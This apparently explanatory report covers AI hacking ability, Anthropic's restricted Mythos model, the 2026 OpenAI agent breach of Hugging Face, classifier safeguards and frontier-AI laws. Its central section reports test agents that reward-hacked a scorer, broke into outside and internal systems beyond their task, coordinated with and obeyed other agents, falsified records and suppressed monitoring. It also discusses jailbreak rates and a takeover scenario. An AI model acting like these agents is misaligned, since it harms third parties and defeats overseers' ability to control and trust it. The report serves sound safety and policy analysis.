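The model was restricted because it could both find flaws and write working exploits for them. Writing an exploit has often taken rare expertise, even after a flaw is found. A model that can do both could let many more people attack software flaws that have no patch.

Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. The partners included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Billions of people use these companies' software, so a single repair can protect many of them. Delaying a wider release also gave Anthropic time to study how people might misuse the model and to design safeguards.

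One of sceptics' two main objections was that Anthropic was exaggerating, as critics had accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2 in 2019. In May, Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* still treated it as an open question whether Mythos was a game changer or "a load of hot air". The charge of exaggeration looks weak now, given the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in Mythos Preview.

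The other objection was that restricting Mythos would achieve little because weaker models could do the same work. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. It concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind the best models.

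How much this proves depends on what the researchers gave the cheap models, because recognising a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A fair comparison would have each model search the same complete program without hints, and would count the false alarms. If a weak model reports a thousand flaws and only three are real, people still have to do most of the work of identifying those three.

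Even if Mythos was far ahead in April, defenders had only a short head start, since by August Z.ai was preparing to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. By then, Anthropic had also released stronger Claude models more widely. In September, it reported finding no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against such use. The finding is encouraging but covers only what Anthropic detected, and attackers could still choose models with weaker protections.

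### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In 2024, American officials at the event where Kaiser spoke thought AI still gave defenders a clear advantage. By November 2026, David Chismon of the NCSC expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The change has more to do with how long defenders need to act on a model's findings than with who has the better model.

Defenders benefit from AI that finds software flaws. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that its system of AI agents had helped researchers find 16 previously unknown flaws in Windows, four of them critical, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New Agentic AI Security Multi-Model Defense System* (2026). Google uses AI to find flaws and write fixes. Software makers can also use AI to search their code for flaws before they release it, when attackers usually can't see the code.

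After release, however, the maker has to confirm a flaw, write a repair, test it and publish it, and every user then has to install it. Publishing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to find out what was wrong, as the agents on the exposed server did. For a flaw that nobody exploited earlier, the number of days a user is exposed is roughly

$$\text{days exposed} = \text{days until the user installs the repair} - \text{days until attackers have an exploit}$$

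with both counted from the day the repair comes out. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days and attackers take 4. The hospital is exposed for 26 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, a fairly small change. But a company that used to install repairs within 4 days was just fast enough before, and is now exposed for 3 days. Faster exploits therefore do the most to erode the protection of organisations that were already careful.

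The formula also leaves out how many organisations attackers can reach in that time. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German report on Google's November findings, describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that began four days after two flaws in a print-management program became public. The attackers probably used a language model. A slow human attacker might have reached only a few of the organisations before the rest installed the patch.

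Google's count of exploited zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but August may have been unusual, better detection could also raise the count, and the count doesn't show how many attackers used AI. Many exploits that models write don't work. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language on October 21, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and security staff had to check them.

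As defenders find more vulnerabilities, organisations also have more patches to install. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, calls the expected surge a "patch wave". He advises organisations to start with systems reachable from the internet and to let updates install automatically where possible. Some old systems can't take updates, so their owners have to replace them. This is expensive, so organisations with little money and old equipment may fall further behind even if AI makes well-funded ones safer.

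Defenders also need more assurance than attackers before they let agents act, because a hospital, for example, can't risk an agent disconnecting a machine that patients depend on. Chismon considers this more an organisational problem than a technical one, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He suggests automating the least risky actions first, such as advising a person, while researchers look for ways to prove that other actions are safe.

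A more lasting improvement would be software that doesn't contain certain kinds of flaw. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Unlike testing, which tries a limited number of inputs, a proof can cover all of them. The work used to be so slow that people reserved it for small, critical programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

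In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which programmers use as shared components of larger programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Claude sometimes found bugs and had to repair them before the proof would work. Some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers have long used memory errors to take over computers, so removing them from widely shared libraries could protect many programs.

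A proof covers only the property it was written to prove, under its stated conditions. The exception to the login check that criminals planned to exploit in May wasn't a memory error, so a proof of memory safety wouldn't have ruled it out. Such a proof also wouldn't have stopped the attackers who used valid credentials to sign in to the systems of ConnectWise's customers. To limit that kind of attack, a company has to give each application only the access it needs and be able to cancel its credentials quickly.

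## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on practice targets, and they left the test to look for ways to get a better score. This differs from the attacks by criminals and governments, which people started even when AI did most of the work.

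Smaller cases preceded the attack. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

The Hugging Face attack is much better documented than most. OpenAI published its own account on August 26, and outside investigators published theirs the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and their "chains of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. A chain of thought is good evidence of what an agent was trying to do, though it may leave out some of what influenced the model. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

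### A hacking test with some safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it meant OpenAI relied on the test environment to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone.

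About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be very persistent and to work with other agents when given a tool for doing so. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its usual safeguards reduced for the test.

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is serious enough to let an attacker in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times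 as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had let some of them work far longer than its products allow, and the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had started leaving each other messages two months earlier. On May 12, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By May 26, some had also reached the internet against OpenAI's restrictions. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

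On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The responders on duty advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

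Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the problem as an ordinary security flaw, so the fix didn't address the cause of the agents' behaviour, and the same persistent model went back to work on the same impossible tasks.

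### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so they could have submitted these flags and passed. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine a record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. The agents spent the next several days trying to get past a check that did not exist.

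One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, most aimed at fooling the scorer. Other agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scoring worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents found previously unknown flaws in the platform and began running commands on its systems.

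News of the first success spread through the message board within hours. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. They copied four private code repositories and some other private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access to larger parts.

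Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from July 9 to 13, according to its own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of nearly three actions a minute for four and a half days.

The attack weakened early on July 12, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what the process was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

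Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After an alert on July 19 about activity in OpenAI's own network, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers. OpenAI announced this on July 21. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI noticed anything.

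### Why an agent would attack a company to pass a test

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but, as KQED points out, not to leave the test or break into another company. Each step still made sense as a way to get a passing score, given what the agents believed:

| Obstacle | The agents' response |
|---|---|
| The task was impossible as set | Look for the flag some other way |
| An agent working alone had too little information | Ask other agents and get onto the internet |
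| The agents had the flag but expected the scorer to reject it | Find out how the scorer worked |
| Records that might explain the scoring were private | Break into Hugging Face to look for them |
| An agent's own record showed that it had cheated | Try to change the record |

An agent could have stopped and reported that its task was broken, as OpenAI would have wanted, but doing so would not have produced a flag.

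This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. OpenAI found that training had sometimes encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

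To find out what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several. The system listed getting access to the scorer or information about it for 97 agents, getting a solution or records of earlier attempts for 89, and helping other agents for 21. When asked for one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

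OpenAI first said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", according to SC Media. In its August post, OpenAI still described looking for solutions as a primary driver, but added that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag. This favours the investigators' explanation, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the motives overlap and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

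The desire for a good score doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some ran experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One agent told a volunteer to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. But an agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to.

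OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents shared a task and benefited from helping each other. That seems plausible, since a model that has learned to help its teammates might treat any agent it meets as a teammate. OpenAI's review found that agents rarely improvised ways to communicate during training, but the more serious cases increased sharply over the run.

### What the agents knew and what they hid

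The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as permission, although the third agent had no authority to give it.

Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical and left the message board. In another case, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The second agent had found the first way into Hugging Face. The agents had some ethical limits but applied them very unevenly. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

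The investigators found no case of an agent warning a human, and only three to six agents that considered it. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. A clear way to report problems might have helped those few, but most agents apparently never thought of telling a human.

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 percent). All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of a method. The falsifications were aimed at the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. But investigators may have to rely on the same records, so a method developed to fool a scorer could also fool them.

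OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The investigators, however, saw falsified output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which had invited them for two and then asked them back twice as they found gaps in the data. They told The Indian Express that their view of the incident changed a lot over those visits, and that they understood only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. Their view might have changed again with another week.

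OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which in practice covered July 7 to 13. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training or how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows why an investigator who needs the company's goodwill isn't fully independent.

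The investigators had too much material to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the agents' reasoning. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to its users, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

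Despite these problems, the figures for the size of the group are fairly solid. The investigators could count messages directly, and after tracing a random sample of 100 messages to their senders, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts seemed to have small gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90 percent of what agents did there. Claims about motives, ethical doubts and attempts to hide from humans are less certain because they depend more on an AI system's reading of long, jargon-filled text, and that system could easily have missed a rare case of serious deception.

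### The break-in at OpenAI itself

After July 13, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. By July 19 they had gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers and accessed some of the company's secret keys. They also set up connections that may have exposed part of the internal system to the internet. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customers' data.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that this later episode was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. His view is reasonable, because an AI company trains, tests and monitors its models on its own computers. But the outside investigators could not examine this episode, so the public account of it comes mostly from OpenAI.

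According to that account, on July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would therefore not have been enough.

### Bad test design or a step toward losing control?

Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident was "less about models ‘going rogue’" and more about infrastructure and the controls around the models. In this view, a system pursuing a goal will use any method that works, including ones its owners never considered. Its owners therefore have to put the controls outside the model, where its reasoning can't override them.

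OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, connected them to a shared service with unknown flaws and didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on the test. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in the test when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

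But better controls around the models might not have been enough. The company made both estimates after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If 700 attackers became seven, those seven could still do damage, and a single agent started the message board. Brandwine's argument also doesn't explain why so many agents continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds.

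Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the incident as a step toward humans losing control of AI. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. In earlier cases, single agents typically took shortcuts on their own tasks, whereas here hundreds worked together for days and passed projects on to successors. Cotra worries that a more capable group could secretly establish itself inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control over the development of future models.

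The break-in at OpenAI partly supports the early part of this story. Agents reached the company's internal systems, and a different model later used what they had left behind. The rest is much more speculative. These agents were trying to pass a test, often got in each other's way and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have tried harder to hide if they had been focused on fooling people instead of the scorer. That may be true, but the investigation didn't examine whether they would have done anything more harmful. "More than 50%" is her impression of how far things have gone, and no agreed scale exists to check it against.

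OpenAI combines both views in its own account, attributing the incident to gaps in its safeguards as well as to reward hacking, excessive persistence, unauthorised communication and the agents' tendency to adopt each other's goals. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models are approaching a level where real loss of control is possible. This is a more serious admission than a company would make if it only wanted to blame a badly designed test.

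However, OpenAI's technical report also blames the incident on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is hard to accept when agents had been sending messages and getting around internet restrictions for two months. The particular combination of flaws may have been rare, but persistent agents, broken tasks and shared computer systems are all common in AI development. I think the most convincing explanation is that poor controls gave the agents the opportunity and training made them likely to take it. If only the controls were fixed, the next group of agents would still look for ways around them.

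### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights and paused part of the training of its newest models. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company is also building more strongly isolated test environments with less internet access.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like this, the responders in June would have had to justify letting the run continue.

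OpenAI is also changing its training, rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes address the causes of the agents' misbehaviour more directly. It isn't yet clear how well they will work, since a model could also learn to call a difficult task broken.

Monitoring can also fail. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

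### California's lawsuit

State officials began asking questions within weeks of the attack. Several states, including Alabama, wrote to OpenAI in August, and on August 24 Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). California sued on November 16.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The case therefore doesn't depend on showing that OpenAI wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

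The state's two main claims are that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or many people.

The suit covers more than the Hugging Face attack. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The 80 cases are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Still, they make it harder to describe July's events as an isolated accident.

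California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

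OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The shared problem is a reason to regulate all the companies, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. The strongest evidence for that claim, the decision in June to let the test continue, comes from OpenAI's technical report. In the company's favour, the agents used previously unknown flaws, so it could not have foreseen their exact route. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

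## Company safeguards and laws, 2023 to 2026

California sued OpenAI mainly under laws that apply to any business. By then, AI companies had spent three years building their own safeguards, and California had a law written specifically for the most powerful models.

Companies introduced many of their safeguards after a particular harm or a worrying test result. For example, OpenAI added new release checks after one of its models flattered users, and Anthropic applied stricter weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The weapons safeguards have the most elaborate rules, and Anthropic has published figures on how well some of them work.

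### From a test to a stricter safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy used "if-then" commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain threshold, such as being able to help make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. The third, ASL-3, is meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal.

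These safeguards and laws depend on tests that are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models come out before the trials finish.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought the omissions had made little difference.

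In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection it was planning for ASL-3:

1. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the group of users.
2. Classifiers check requests and answers immediately, and score an answer while the model is still writing it.
3. Slower monitoring examines answers in more depth. A cheap model might scan them first and pass anything suspicious to a better one.
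4. When someone finds a new way around the safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are layered, in May 2025. An attack that gets past one layer may still fail at the next, but layering helps less if the same method gets past several of them.

### The false-alarm problem

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless requests would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 50 flagged requests would be harmful, so a company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people.

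The table repeats the calculation with two lower false-alarm rates, which Anthropic has published for its own classifiers. The number of harmful requests and the 95 percent catch rate are still invented.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms per million requests | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |

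Even at the lowest rate, about five in six flagged requests are harmless. If only 10 requests in a million were harmful, the share of flagged requests that are harmful would fall back to about 2 percent.

The 0.38 percent figure comes from Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on artificial examples generated from a list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but made the model 23.7 percent more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, acknowledges that the cost and the extra refusals had limited the first version's practical use.

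The newer version works in two stages. First, a "probe" looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. Only these go to a second classifier, which uses more computation and reads the request and the answer together. If the probe flags a harmless exchange by mistake, the second check therefore takes some computing time, but the user never notices.

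In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 percent to computing costs. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for many different questions, though a public contest against the first version had produced one.

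This is a large improvement, but real attacks could succeed more often than once in 198,000 attempts. Many of the attempts may have been variations on the same failed idea, and an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse or share it. However, some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so a person who gets past the classifier may get a bad answer. In one test of advanced science questions, accuracy fell from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent.

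The results also cover only one company's classifiers, which mainly target weapons. Across the industry, attackers still succeed at a moderately high rate, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. A classifier detects only what its developer trained it to detect, which is why Anthropic's classifiers barely hindered the scientists redesigning toxins.

### Checking users and banning accounts

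A classifier can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both ask the same question, so a company may have to find out who is asking. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to relax safeguards for some partners after checking that they were trustworthy and their work was beneficial. Access to Mythos Preview similarly depended on who the user was, since it was released only to selected organisations.

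Such checks reduce the harm that false alarms do to legitimate research. But they only establish who opened an account, and someone else may be using it, as happened with stolen keys and with the reseller that gave scientists access to Claude. They also favour people at well-known institutions over others with equally good reasons for asking, such as independent security researchers.

Account bans have a similar weakness, since that reseller returned within days of being banned. A ban still delays the attacker, and the evidence behind it may be more useful than the ban itself if the company shares it. Google's warning to a software maker in 2026, for example, may have prevented a mass attack. However, companies mostly decide what to share and with whom. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on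 ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies made most of these arrangements voluntarily. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test models for security risks before release and share information about dangers. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Neither agreement included penalties.

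Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet some of the highest standards by itself. RAND had concluded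 that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Williams and Freund give another reason. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed one. This is a good argument against making a burdensome duty depend on a company's judgement of its own models, though having outsiders make the judgement would also solve the problem.

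The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections in the first group and moves stronger security against state hackers to the second. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The old promise was weaker than many people had believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out this footnote but add that Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding.

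Their first reaction was negative, but they became more favourable after studying the details. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

The timing partly supports the critics. On February 10, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risks. The change removed that duty when it might soon have applied,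 though Anthropic wasn't avoiding an imminent pause, since it had just published such a report on Opus 4.6 anyway.

The new policy also left out hacking, which the old one had listed as an ability under assessment. Anthropic still held back Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. A company can evidently be careful without a written rule, but outsiders then have no rule to cite if it is less careful next time.

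Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that the company evaluates itself.

### Four sets of legal duties

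A voluntary framework can change whenever the company wants. GAO also notes that developers' incentives mainly favour better performance over security. Laws have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into duties:

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
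| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, these companies must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, protect its weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Smaller developers of such models must publish a simpler report.

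New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. The New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also allows only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

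New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties, so it wouldn't necessarily be penalised for breaking a commitment that appears only in its voluntary policy.

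In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, making it the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Under the version that passed the state senate, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

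These auditors check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but they don't have to decide whether the framework is any good. A company with low standards could therefore pass, although readers could see what those standards were.

The European Union's rules require more. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code sets reporting deadlines of, for example, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Providers give much of their safety paperwork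 to regulators without publishing it.

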